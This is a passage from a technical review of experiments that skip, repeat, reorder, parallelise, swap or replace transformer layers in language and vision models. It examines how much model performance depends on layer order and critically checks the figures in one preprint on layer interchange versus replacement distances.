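so that K passes together added about as much as one ordinary pass. With two half-strength passes through four middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average score on 16 tasks rose by 0.55 percentage points. With six layers it fell by 0.82 points, and with all 28 by 27.73.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, found a similar contrast in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They took each possible block of consecutive layers in turn and ran it three times. Every version did worse on WinoGrande than the intact model, which scored 68.75 per cent, and some were close to guessing. Averaging the repeated states with the normal one removed the drop in accuracy. The best block then scored 69.53 per cent, but the uncertainty was about 1.3 points, so this is not clear evidence of a gain. Results for Llama 3 8B were less consistent.

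Results were similar in a larger model. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added a loop to Qwen3-8B without further training, raising the number of layer passes from 36 to 45. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 per cent on GSM8K and from 76.0 to 76.6 per cent on a harder mathematics test, but neither change was statistically significant. Results also seem to vary with model size, since *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that duplicating selected layers consistently helped models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and harmed those with 7 billion or more.

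All these models kept every original layer and only added passes, whereas in Llama 2 the copies replaced original layers. The results therefore show that a layer can run repeatedly without severely harming performance if the total step stays small, but not that one middle layer can substitute for another. A closer test would replace Llama 2's middle layers with copies of the centre layer, scaled so that their combined update is as long as that of the original layers. If that version still did worse than skipping the layers, overshooting could no longer explain the failure.

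### Reversing and shuffling

Reversing the middle layers of Llama 2 changes the layer order much more than the image-network experiments did. In a 32-layer model, reversing 15 layers flips the order of 105 of the 496 pairs of layers, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.58. Veit and colleagues' most scrambled network had a tau of 0.84, with no blocks swapped between stages.

Sun and colleagues found that performance declined gradually with both reversed and random order. Random order did less damage, and they suggest this is because it leaves some pairs of layers in their original sequence, while a full reversal leaves none. A random arrangement of 15 layers keeps about half of the 105 pairs in order on average. Both versions run the same layers once each, at full strength, so the difference between them can only come from order. The middle layers of Llama 2 therefore depend on their order to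 some extent.

The size of that dependence is harder to judge. Reordering may do less harm than skipping because the layers share a code, or just because the interactions between them are small, as the first-order algebra showed. We can't tell from the ranking alone how much each contributes.

Calvo González and colleagues interpret the model's tolerance of shuffling as a sign that many layers work at the same level of abstraction, rather than each building on features from the one before. The result is evidence against a strict hierarchy with one level per layer. It is still compatible with a few broad levels of several layers each, because shuffling layers 15 to 25 never moves any of them before layer 14 or after layer 26.

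### Averaging parallel layers

If the order of the middle layers matters less than whether they run at all, they might be able to run in parallel. Sun and colleagues gave M middle layers the same input and averaged their outputs. To their surprise, this hurt performance more than reversing the layers did.

Averaging changes more than the order. Each layer's output is x + g_i(x), where g_i(x) is its update, so the average is

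x + (1/M) Σ g_i(x).

The input keeps its full strength, but the summed update is divided by M. With 15 layers, each contributes a fifteenth of its usual update, and together they add at most about as much as one layer normally would. The model is closer to one that skips the layers than to one that runs them. This could explain why running the layers in parallel ranked between skipping and reversing them, even if the layers didn't depend on each other.

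When Calvo González and colleagues ran layers in parallel, they added the updates at full strength. Perplexity rose to 9.3 when layers 17 to 27 ran in parallel, close to the 9.1 for shuffling layers 15 to 25. The layer ranges differ, but the researchers describe the overall results of both methods as similar. So when the updates are added, running layers in parallel no longer looks much worse than changing their order.

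They also ran neighbouring layers in parallel pairs, assuming that local order matters less than the order of distant layers. Pairing layers 4 to 29 raised perplexity by 2.9, about as much as running ten later layers all at once. Groups of three did worse than pairs. These figures don't show whether neighbouring layers interact less than distant ones. Running ten layers at once removes the interactions within 45 pairs of layers, while the pairing removes only about a dozen but also affects the more sensitive early layers.

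Averaging divides the sum of the parallel layers' updates by M, and looping the layers can partly compensate for this. If the updates change little from one pass to the next, k passes add about k/M times the sum of the updates from one pass. Sun and colleagues tried up to 28 passes and found that the best number was roughly proportional to M, except when almost all the layers were in parallel. We would expect this if looping mainly compensates for the division by M. When M was 1, there was no division to compensate for, and three passes were worse than one.

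The researchers tried loops for a different reason. In their analogy, a painter who specialises in wheels may add them only after seeing the body of a car, so some layers may contribute only once others have prepared the input. The size of the updates alone doesn't explain the ranking. With 15 layers and three passes, the looped version applies only about a fifth of the summed update, yet it beat random order, which applies every update at full strength. The later passes let each layer respond to the others' output. Weak updates may also do less harm when they arrive in the wrong order. Comparing looped and unlooped versions with the same total update would help to separate these effects.

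Zou and colleagues tested dependence on earlier layers without changing the scale of any update. They gave one layer of LLaMA-7B the input of an earlier layer and left the other terms in the running total unchanged. If the earlier layer is the immediate predecessor, this removes exactly δ, the part of the later layer's update that depends on the predecessor having run first. Most middle layers could take their predecessor's input with little change in perplexity, while layers near either end were more sensitive. For typical predictions, most middle layers evidently don't depend on their immediate predecessor's result, though they may still depend on results that have built up over many layers.

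Zou and colleagues also ran groups of layers in parallel and found that fine-tuning on half a billion tokens almost restored the original performance. They suggest that the middle layers may inherently work as an ensemble. But fine-tuning can also teach layers to work without a result they previously used, so recovery is weak evidence that the original layers were independent.

### Arithmetic and reasoning

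Scores on ARC and GSM8K fell faster than scores on the other benchmarks under most of the interventions, including skipping layers, reversing them and running them in parallel. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They consider this consistent with the model doing some order-dependent reasoning within a single pass through its layers.

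A GSM8K question about the cost of three sets of clothes illustrates the problem. Both the intact Llama 2 7B and the version with parallel layers set up the right calculations.

| Calculation | Intact model | Parallel layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × $16.50 | $49.50 | $50.50 |
| 3 × $22.50 | $67.50 | $70.50 |
| 3 × $42 | $126 | $142 |
| Total | $243 | $192.50 |

The altered model got all three multiplications wrong and then added the results incorrectly, since they actually sum to $263. Only three layers ran in parallel in this example, by the numbering that Sun and colleagues use elsewhere.

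A model writes the steps of a solution one after another, with a separate pass through its layers for each token, so reordering the layers doesn't reorder the steps. It could disrupt a calculation that has to happen inside one pass, such as finding the first digits of a product. The correct plan and incorrect products in this example fit that explanation. But this is a single example, and averaging had also cut each of the three layers' updates to a third, which may have contributed to the errors.

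The benchmark scores are less specific to layer order. ARC and GSM8K also declined fastest under skipping, which leaves the remaining layers in their original order, so their steep decline under reversal could reflect a general sensitivity to damage. To show that order matters more for reasoning, we would have to find that the loss from reordering layers, as a fraction of the loss from skipping the same layers, is larger on reasoning benchmarks than on the others.

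Longer solutions also give small errors more chances to spoil the answer. Suppose an intervention lowers a model's accuracy on each calculation from 95 to 85 per cent. On a problem with one calculation, the model keeps 89 per cent of its original score. On a problem with five calculations of the same kind, all of which must be right, its accuracy falls from 77 to 44 per cent, which is only 57 per cent of its original score.

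Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested whether this compounding fully explained the losses in mathematics. They removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some deletions sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and on a programming test, while scores for summarising news articles mostly stayed stable. Summaries are also many tokens long, so length alone can't explain the difference.

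They then gave Llama 200 short prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle substantially lowered both the accuracy and the probability of the correct token, so deletion damages arithmetic even when the model doesn't have to write out a solution. This agrees with the clothing example, but it is evidence that arithmetic needs particular layers, not that it needs them in a particular order. Running the same test with the layers reversed or shuffled would give better evidence about order.

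The format of the questions doesn't fully explain the difference either. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compares two multiple-choice benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. MathQA, a set of mathematical problems, was sensitive to deletions across more of the network than HellaSwag. The largest drops the paper reports from removing early layers were modest, at 6 percentage points for ordinary accuracy.

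The extra fragility also extends beyond mathematics. Calvo González and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with pairs of layers running in parallel from layer 10 to layer 28. In this version, both feed-forward parts of a pair also received the two layers' combined attention output, so the layers in each pair could still share some information. The last column below uses Sun and colleagues' normalisation, with 25 per cent as the score for guessing.

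| Benchmark | Intact | Paired layers | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.2% | 73.7% | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 45.2% | 42.4% | 0.86 |
| ARC Challenge | 52.0% | 44.9% | 0.74 |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 35.2% | 0.49 |

MMLU covers 57 subjects, including history and law, and much of it tests knowledge. Its steep decline suggests that changing the layers can sharply lower a benchmark score even when the questions don't require many steps of reasoning. Difficulty, as measured by the intact model's score, isn't enough to predict the decline, because OpenBookQA started from almost the same score as MMLU and lost far less. The benchmarks differ in too many ways for the contrast between reasoning and semantic tasks alone to explain the results.

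### Differences between models

Mistral-7B responded to the interventions much as Llama 2 did, which Sun and colleagues find unsurprising because the two models have similar architectures. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially when its layers ran in a different order. Since BERT was fine-tuned, the evidence that frozen models broadly tolerate reordering comes mainly from Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

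Sun and colleagues also measured hidden-state similarity in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They found the same division into beginning, middle and ending layers, with a clear boundary even at 70 million parameters. By this measure, Pythia's middle layers share a representation space too, yet Pythia tolerates reordering less well than Llama 2. The pattern of hidden-state similarity therefore doesn't predict how much a model depends on the order of its layers.

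Tolerance also varies among Llama models. When Calvo González and colleagues paired layers 14 to 28 of Llama 2 7B, accuracy on MMLU fell from 45.8 to 45.3 per cent. Pairing layers 13 to 25 of Llama 3.2 3B, a similar share of its 28 layers, lowered accuracy from 56.1 to 46.9 per cent. Fine-tuning the paired layers raised it to 53.0 per cent, and further training didn't help. The researchers suggest that layers in smaller models depend more closely on each other, but the two models also belong to different generations, so size may not be the reason.

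## Replacing a layer versus exchanging two layers

Sun and colleagues found that repeating one middle layer damaged Llama 2 far more than shuffling the middle layers did, but they altered many layers at once. Garcia's May 2026 preprint, *Layer Equivalence Is Not a Property of Layers Alone* (also titled *No Free Swap*), compares replacing one layer with another to exchanging the two, one pair at a time. Garcia claims that the choice of test can change which layers look safe to remove.

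### Two distances between layers

Garcia runs the intact model and an altered model on the same prompts and averages the KL divergence between their predictions. Let KL(i ← j) be the average after copying layer j's weights into position i, and KL(i ↔ j) the average after the two layers trade places. Then

replacement distance = max( KL(i ← j), KL(j ← i) )

interchange distance = KL(i ↔ j).

The replacement test puts each layer of a pair in the other's place and keeps the worse of the two results, so two layers count as similar only if each can stand in for the other. The results can differ because an early layer may tolerate replacement better than a later one that relies on particular earlier results.

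Using the worse direction overstates the gap between the replacement and interchange distances, although Garcia calls this rule conservative and argues that it understates the gap. Across 32 neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, the mean replacement distance was 1.13 using the worse direction, 0.75 using the average of both and 0.37 using the better one. The interchange distance is the same in each case, so the worse direction gives the widest gap. The rule hardly affects the ranking of pairs, though, as the same five pairs were the most similar under both the worse direction and the average.

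The two distances differed widely in Qwen3-8B. Garcia treats layers as at least conditionally similar if their distance is below 0.10. Among 102 pairs up to three layers apart, 18 had an interchange distance below this threshold, but none had a replacement distance below it. Layers 25 and 26 (counting from zero) had an interchange distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.05, although the interchange distance was lower still for every pair. In GPT-2 Medium, the lowest interchange distance and the lowest replacement distance were both about 0.036.

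### Choosing layers to remove

Garcia then used each distance to choose which layers to delete, deleted them without retraining, and measured perplexity on 5,000 words of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the percentage increase in perplexity. Each entry in the last row comes from one random set of layers.

| Layers chosen by | Qwen, 1 removed | Qwen, 3 | Qwen, 5 | Llama, 1 removed | Llama, 3 | Llama, 5 |
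|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5 | 10.2 | 45.4 | 9.2 | 40.3 | 85.0 |
| Replacement | 11.2 | 48.1 | 116.5 | 9.2 | 39.1 | 84.7 |
| Chance | 6.6 | 17.2 | – | 20.2 | 40.4 | 142.1 |

On Qwen, removing three layers did almost five times as much damage when Garcia chose them by replacement as when he chose them by interchange. On Llama, the two methods tied, even though they led to different choices of layers. Garcia attributes the difference between the models to the size of the replacement distances, which in Llama are low enough for most pairs that either method gives reasonable candidates for removal. The ratio between the two distances doesn't explain it, because the interchange distance for neighbouring pairs averaged 0.30 of the replacement distance in Llama and 0.37 in Qwen.

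At three layers, neither method beat a random choice of layers on Llama. On Qwen, the layers chosen by replacement did much worse than random ones, which accounts for most of the difference between the two methods. Garcia tried two versions of the interchange method on Qwen. The 10.2 per cent figure comes from a set restricted to layers 15 to 21. A set spread over more of the model raised perplexity by 15.3 per cent, close to the random set's 17.2. Both versions did far better than replacement.

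It is also unclear how the distances led to these choices. Garcia describes scoring each layer by its lowest distance to any partner and removing the layers with the lowest scores first. In Qwen, layers 25 and 26 have the lowest interchange distance, so interchange should have started with one of them, but it started with layer 17. Layers 15 and 17 have the lowest replacement distance, so replacement should have started with one of them, which would have been a layer from the set now credited to interchange, but it started with layer 32.

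The choice of layers may date from an earlier measurement with fewer and shorter prompts, although Garcia reports that the new measurement ranked the pairs in the same order. The experiment shows that removing layers 15, 17 and 20 is much safer than removing layers 28, 31 and 32. It is weaker evidence that interchange distance is the better guide.

Pythia-1.4B gives some independent support. Its lowest interchange distance was between layers 19 and 20, and its lowest replacement distance in this comparison was between layers 9 and 10. Removing three layers chosen by interchange raised perplexity by 63.0 per cent, compared with 110.5 per cent for three chosen by replacement. A later run on a different stretch of text gave increases of 61.8 and 172.0 per cent, respectively.

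### Copying a neighbour or leaving a gap

Pruning removes a layer, whereas replacement puts a copy of another layer in its place. Garcia measured the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium after each operation on layers 4 and 5, the pair with the lowest replacement distance in that model.

| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Delete layer 4 | 5.6% |
| Replace layer 4 by layer 5 | 5.5% |
| Delete layer 5 | 5.1% |
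| Replace layer 5 by layer 4 | 6.6% |

Garcia suggests that such layers compute approximately the same function. If they did, a copy of one should recover most of what the model loses when the other is missing. In one direction the copy recovered almost nothing, and in the other it made the model worse. The replacement distance therefore seems to be low because each layer contributes little on its own, not because either can replace the other.

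This agrees with the first-order algebra. If the two updates have equal length and are at right angles, the difference between them is about 41 per cent longer than either, so replacing a layer disturbs the stream more than deleting it.

In Qwen3-8B, replacing a layer with a copy of another may do much more harm than deleting it. Deleting layer 17 raised perplexity by 2.5 per cent, and deleting layers 15 and 20 together raised it by 3.7 per cent. Both correspond to an increase of less than 0.04 in the average prediction loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The replacement distance between layers 15 and 17, measured as KL divergence, is much larger, at 0.171. KL divergence and the increase in loss are roughly comparable, because they would be equal if the model's probabilities matched the text perfectly, but Garcia measured them on different text.

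A high replacement distance may therefore come mainly from running one layer twice, which harmed Llama 2 when Sun and colleagues repeated its centre layer. Pruning does not cause this harm. Measuring the KL divergence for deletion on the same prompts would show how much of each replacement distance comes from losing a layer and how much from the extra copy.

### Damage from joint removal

Deleting layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.1 per cent, layer 13 by 6.5 per cent and layer 15 by 5.4 per cent. Deleting layers 5 and 15 together raised it by 11.8 per cent, and deleting all three raised it by 22.3 per cent. Garcia compares the last figure with a sum of 16.5 per cent for the three separate deletions, but those increases add up to 17.0 per cent.

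Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the percentage increases should be compounded rather than added. If each deletion added a fixed amount to the loss, perplexity would rise by 10.8 per cent for two layers and 18.0 per cent for three. Measured by loss, the three deletions together did about 22 per cent more damage than the sum of their separate effects, so the damage from deleting these layers compounds moderately.

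The effect can be much stronger. Layers 2 and 3 of the same model were individually the least important by another pruning score that Garcia tested. Removing layer 3 alone raised perplexity by 5.3 per cent, but removing both raised it by 63.2 per cent. The two layers may be redundant, like the pair in the three-number example, where either layer can do a job that at least one must do. Alternatively, each deletion may push the stream further from anything the later layers received in training. The perplexity figures alone don't distinguish these explanations.

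Removing layer 2 is not especially harmful when it is paired with a different layer. On a shorter test text, removing layers 2 and 16 raised perplexity by only 6.5 per cent. Garcia found this pair with a search that measured the perplexity of many combinations and kept the best three at each step. Removing two layers chosen by their individual interchange scores raised perplexity by 13.3 per cent on the same text. On Qwen3-8B, removing five layers chosen by a similar search on separate text raised perplexity by 30.0 per cent, compared with 45.4 per cent for the earlier interchange set. Scores for separate layers or pairs evidently miss interactions that matter when several layers are removed together.

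The spacing of the removed layers also matters, but its effect differs between models. Removing five widely spaced random layers from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 45.5 per cent, slightly less than the 52.4 per cent from removing five layers chosen by interchange. On Qwen, the closely grouped interchange set did better than the spread-out one. Garcia hypothesizes that Qwen has a wider zone of tolerant middle layers.

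### Interchange distance and the cost of deletion

Both layers still run after an interchange, so a low distance doesn't measure how much the network would lose without one of them. Garcia's argument for using the distance in pruning fails when layers commute but aren't independent, as in the doubling example. Even independent layers can both be necessary, as in the three-number example.

Garcia therefore relies on experiments. For each pair of layers, Garcia took whichever single deletion harmed performance less and computed the rank correlation between that harm and the pair's distance. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by harm.

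| Model | Interchange | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Interchange distance partly predicts how much deleting a layer harms the model. But replacement distance predicted this better in both models, including Qwen, where the layers supposedly chosen by replacement did so badly. A score can correlate well with the harm across the whole model because it separates the fragile layers at the ends from the tolerant ones in the middle, but it may still be a poor guide to which middle layer is best to delete.

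A small rise in perplexity can also accompany a large loss of ability. Removing layer 17 from Qwen3-8B, which Garcia had chosen as the safest layer to remove, raised perplexity by only 2.5 per cent and lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 74.6 to 71.4 per cent. But accuracy on LAMBADA, the word-prediction test, fell from 66.2 to 49.6 per cent.

### Distance between the two layers

Interchange does less harm than replacement mainly when the two layers are neighbours. The table shows the interchange distance divided by the replacement distance for pairs one to four layers apart, so a value below 1 means that interchange did less harm. It covers Qwen3-8B and two 16-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch. These two models have 152 million parameters each and differ only in how they represent token position.

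| Model | 1 apart | 2 apart | 3 apart | 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, absolute positions (median) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Small model, rotary positions (median) | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3-8B (mean) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.98 | – |

Elsewhere in the preprint, the Qwen averages are 0.37, 0.79 and 0.96, but they follow the same trend.

We would expect some of this from how the tests work. Swapping two neighbours reverses the order of one pair of layers, but swapping two layers that are four positions apart reverses the order of seven pairs. Swapping also puts two layers in positions they weren't trained in, while replacement does this to only one. As the distance grows, swapping disrupts the order more, so the benefit of keeping both layers has to be larger to outweigh the disruption.

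The average ratio also fell with depth in another set of small models trained from scratch, from 1.37 with 6 layers to 1.01 with 12 and 0.60 with 24. Deeper networks tend to have smaller updates, so by the first-order algebra, the ratio should fall even if layers in deeper models don't become more alike.

### Changes during training

EleutherAI published copies of its Pythia models saved at intermediate training steps. Garcia used these to track the mean gap (the replacement distance minus the interchange distance) in two 24-layer models. For neighbouring pairs, it rose from 0.035 before training to 0.263 after the last step (143,000) in Pythia-410M, and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia-1.4B. Most of the growth came late in training. For pairs up to three layers apart, the mean gap after 1,000 steps was 0.014 in the smaller model and −0.005 in the larger one.

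In the larger model, the gap widened unevenly across the layers. Its final mean was higher than in the smaller model, but its median was lower (0.067 compared with 0.148). The widest gap, 2.36, accounts for about a quarter of the total over 23 pairs, and Garcia places that pair at the boundary of the stack. The median therefore describes the middle layers better than the mean does.

Garcia interprets the growth as layers becoming specialised for their positions, so that a copy of one layer works poorly in another's position but neighbouring layers can still be swapped. Another possibility is that an untrained model, which makes no useful predictions, produces output that changes little however its layers are altered. Training could then increase both distances by the same factor, which would also increase the difference between them.

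A ratio would avoid this problem, and in the small models trained from scratch it moved the other way. In a 24-layer model with absolute positions, the average ratio rose from 0.38 after 5,000 steps to 0.83 after 30,000. In the matching model with rotary positions, it rose from 0.46 to 0.68. Interchange lost part of its relative advantage over replacement as training went on. These averages mix near and distant pairs, and the models were trained on far less text than Pythia, so they don't refute the Pythia result, but they weaken any general claim that longer training makes layers easier to swap than to replace. The Pythia figures give only the difference between the two distances, so they also don't establish whether tolerance of interchange itself rose or fell.

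### Switching off rotary positions

The two tests agreed in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each token's position at the input. Pythia and Qwen instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors inside every attention sublayer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Rotation was therefore a possible cause of the gap.

Garcia tested whether rotation during use caused the gap between interchange and replacement distance by setting every rotation angle to zero in the trained Qwen3-8B and measuring 12 neighbouring pairs again. If it did, the gap should have shrunk. Instead, the gap widened in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the average ratio of interchange to replacement distance fell from 0.304 to 0.259.

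Garcia reports a sign test with p below 0.01, but 10 of 12 pairs widening gives a p-value of about 0.02, or 0.04 for a two-sided test. A more serious problem is that removing the rotation badly damaged the model, whose predictions had an average KL divergence of 2.50 from normal. Distances between layers in the damaged model may not reflect how the layers behave in the working model.

The test also can't rule out an effect of rotation during training, because the weights had already adapted to it. The models trained from scratch are better evidence of that effect's size. At 152 million parameters, the average ratio over all pairs was 1.24 with absolute positions and 1.26 with rotary ones, and neighbouring pairs had a ratio below 1 under both. Llama-3.1-8B also uses rotary positions, yet the two methods of removing layers did equal damage to it.

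### Averaging two layers

Garcia tried merging layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium by averaging their weights, which might work if the two layers computed the same function. Averaging produced a KL divergence of 1.85, about 51 times the replacement distance for the same pair. It raised perplexity by 677 per cent, whereas deleting layer 5 had raised it by 5.1 per cent.

Garcia concludes that the two layers behave alike but have very different weights. But their behaviour may not be so similar, since a copy of one couldn't make up for the loss of the other. Even if they behaved identically, averaging could still fail, because the order of the neurons inside a feed-forward part is arbitrary, like the order of the numbers that pass between layers in a plain stack. So averaging neuron 17 of one layer with neuron 17 of the next may produce a neuron that does neither neuron's job.

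This numbering is internal to each layer. Two layers could read from and write to exactly the same directions of the residual stream and still fail when averaged, so that failure isn't evidence against a shared representation.

### Errors and gaps in the evidence

Some of the preprint's statements conflict with its own results. Garcia writes that interchange distance never exceeded replacement distance for any model and pair tested. This holds for all 31 neighbouring pairs in Llama, but it can't hold for every pair in a 6-layer model where interchange distance averaged 1.37 times replacement distance. In the 152-million-parameter model with absolute positions, interchange distance averaged 3.42 and replacement distance 2.58. Even Pythia-1.4B had a slightly negative mean gap after 1,000 steps.

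Exchanging two layers can change the output more than replacing either one with a copy of the other. Suppose layer A adds 10 + x to its input x, and layer B adds 9.5 + 1.1x. Starting from 0, running A and then B gives 30.5. Exchanging them gives 29, a change of 1.5. Replacing A with a copy of B gives 29.45, a change of 1.05, and replacing B with a copy of A gives 30, a change of 0.5.

The second conflict concerns GPT-2 Medium, where the rank correlation between replacement distance and the damage from deletion was −0.229. A negative correlation means that removing layers with lower distances tended to do more damage, but Garcia interprets it as less. Garcia may have reversed one ranking without saying so, but treats positive correlations as successful predictions for Pythia and Qwen. Unless the sign is a mistake, the correlation on GPT-2 was weak and in the wrong direction. The reported p-value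 of about 0.0001 also overstates the certainty, because the 276 pairs come from only 24 layers and are not independent.

Third, KL divergence can't be negative, so the average of its two directions must be at least half the larger one. For layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the larger is 0.036, so the average should be at least 0.018, but Garcia reports 0.00101. All ten of the closest pairs have the same problem, while the corresponding averages for Qwen meet this minimum.

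The larger figures look more plausible because replacing one of these two layers with the other increased the prediction loss by 0.05 to 0.06, which is much closer to 0.036 than to 0.001. But Garcia's confidence intervals for these pairs go with the smaller figures, so they don't support the claim that the ranking is stable. In the same part of the preprint, Garcia also gives contradictory distances for the last two layers, writing that every pair involving the last layer is above 2.0 and that all neighbouring pairs except the first are below 0.10.

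None of these errors affects the measured perplexities for Qwen and Llama, but the two models' distances are harder to compare because Garcia used 500 prompts of 128 tokens for Qwen and 100 prompts of 64 tokens for Llama. The number of prompts probably matters little, since the ranking of neighbouring pairs in a 24-layer model was almost the same with 100 prompts as with 500. Their length or content may matter more. When Garcia used more and longer prompts for Qwen, the lowest interchange distance rose from 0.018 to 0.056. An effect of that size wouldn't erase the difference between Qwen's lowest replacement distance of 0.171 and Llama's 0.005, but it makes the exact ratio unreliable.

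Mistral-7B adds nothing to the comparison. Garcia lists equal damage under both methods, 24.1 per cent for removing three layers and 72.3 per cent for five, but the figures had to be equal because the replacement figures reuse the layers chosen by interchange. At this scale, the evidence that removal does equal damage under both methods therefore comes only from Llama, and the evidence for a large difference comes only from Qwen.

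Garcia, an independent researcher, wrote the preprint alone and has made the code public. Measuring both distances requires only unlabelled text, and Garcia recommends doing so on any model before removing or merging its layers. Nobody else appears to have repeated the measurements. A replication would need to start by recomputing which layers each distance selects in Qwen3-8B, because the main contrast depends on that selection.

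## Layer order in vision and tabular transformers

The language models in the last three sections were all trained with their layers in a fixed order, so their sensitivity to reordering could come from the transformer architecture or from how they were trained. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) tested this by retraining an image transformer with its layers in random order. They wanted a network that could run across many loosely connected devices, some of which might fail or respond out of order.

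### Training with a random layer order

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors much as a language model processes tokens. It also has an extra vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and collects the information for the final classification. Freiberger and colleagues used ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers and uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network had already been trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

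For comparison, they trained this network in the ordinary way for one more pass through the ImageNet images. It then scored 82.61 per cent with its layers in the normal order and 0.13 per cent with all of them in random order.

In LayerShuffle, each batch of training images passes once through each of the 12 layers in a new random order, and the gradient returns through them in reverse. Training lasted up to 20 passes through the images. In one variant, each layer also receives a learned vector that encodes its current position. In another, each layer has a small classifier trained to predict the layer's position from its output. The table shows the average accuracy of five networks of each kind.

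| Layer order | Ordinary training | LayerShuffle | Position given | Position predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.61% | 75.22% | 75.28% | 74.41% |
| Random | 0.13% | 62.77% | 63.61% | 61.18% |

Random-order training made the network usable in any order, but lowered its accuracy in the original order by about 7 percentage points. LayerShuffle was still 12 points more accurate in the original order than in shuffled ones. There are 479 million ways to order 12 layers, and training used at most about 200,000 batches, so the original order probably never came up. Freiberger and colleagues think the advantage is most likely left over from the network's earlier training in sequence.

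### Shuffling every layer and removing one

The collapse to 0.13 per cent seems to conflict with an earlier result. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) removed single layers from ordinary vision transformers with 86 to 632 million parameters. Accuracy fell substantially only when they removed the first layer. When they kept the first layer and removed several others at random, accuracy fell gradually, and larger models lost less of it.

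But shuffling every layer is a much harsher test than disturbing one layer in the middle. For a 12-layer network, which has 66 pairs of layers, the changes compare as follows.

| Change | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau | First layer stays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one middle layer | 0 | – | Always |
| Swap two middle neighbours | 1 | 0.97 | Always |
| Reverse the middle six layers | 15 | 0.55 | Always |
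| Shuffle all 12 layers | 33 on average | 0 on average | One time in 12 |

A full shuffle usually moves the first layer, the only layer that Bhojanapalli and colleagues couldn't remove. Sun and colleagues shuffled only the middle layers of Llama 2 and kept the outer ones in place, so the collapse of ViT-B/16 under a full shuffle doesn't show that vision transformers depend more on layer order than language models do.

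The misplaced first layer is probably not the whole explanation. If each batch of test images had a new random order, as Freiberger and colleagues describe, about one order in 12 began with the right layer. Those orders can't have averaged more than 1.6 per cent accuracy, or the overall accuracy would be above 0.13 per cent. However, another passage in their paper suggests that they tried only five random orders, in which case the first layer may never have been in place. Shuffling only layers 2 to 11 would settle whether the misplaced first layer is the whole explanation.

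Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that blocking attention between patches in the first layers significantly lowered accuracy, while blocking it in the last layers had little effect. The patch vectors changed little in the later layers, whereas the class token changed slowly at first and rapidly towards the end. Early layers apparently combine information from different patches, and later ones gather it into the class token. If so, running the late layers first would make them gather information before the early layers had combined it.

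Hidden-state similarity averaged over all tokens can suggest that the late layers of ViT-B/16 do almost nothing, even while they are rewriting the class token, which is the only vector the classifier uses. A 224×224-pixel image produces 196 patch vectors and one class token, so the class token makes up only about half a per cent of the average.

ViT-B/16 loses accuracy sharply when several layers are removed, even without reordering. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) used the same published weights that Freiberger and colleagues started from and removed the layers whose output was most similar to their input. Removing one layer lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, and removing four lowered it from 80.3 to 3.3 per cent. The loss from one layer looks larger than Bhojanapalli and colleagues' description suggests, perhaps because the networks'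 final training differed or because similarity is a poor guide to which layer matters least.

The two groups also got different results on how much the parts of a layer depend on each other. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing only attention parts or only feed-forward parts did less harm than removing whole layers, and inferred that the two parts had adapted to each other only to a limited extent. Viespoli and Nanni found that removing whole layers did less harm in DINOv2, a 40-layer vision transformer. The model kept 98.4 per cent of its original accuracy without ten whole layers, but only 83.7 per cent without ten attention parts and 89.5 per cent without ten feed-forward parts.

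A feed-forward part that runs without the attention output it normally receives may do more harm than one that doesn't run, which would be a form of sequential dependence within the layer. But Viespoli and Nanni ranked whole layers, attention parts and feed-forward parts separately, so the deletions may have fallen at different depths. A fairer comparison would remove the attention part, the feed-forward part and then both from the same ten layers.

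### Training with missing layers

Freiberger and colleagues compared LayerShuffle with LayerDrop, which skips layers at random during training but keeps the others in order. They gave each layer a 20 per cent chance of being skipped, so an average of 9.6 layers ran for each batch. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* treats LayerDrop as another name for stochastic depth, the method Veit and colleagues tested on image networks.

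With nine layers left in their original order, LayerShuffle and LayerDrop both scored between 70 and 80 per cent, with LayerDrop slightly ahead. With six layers, they were roughly equal. With three, LayerShuffle scored about 18 per cent and LayerDrop close to zero, even though LayerShuffle had never been trained with a layer missing. Networks that Freiberger and colleagues retrained specifically for three or six layers did much better than either.

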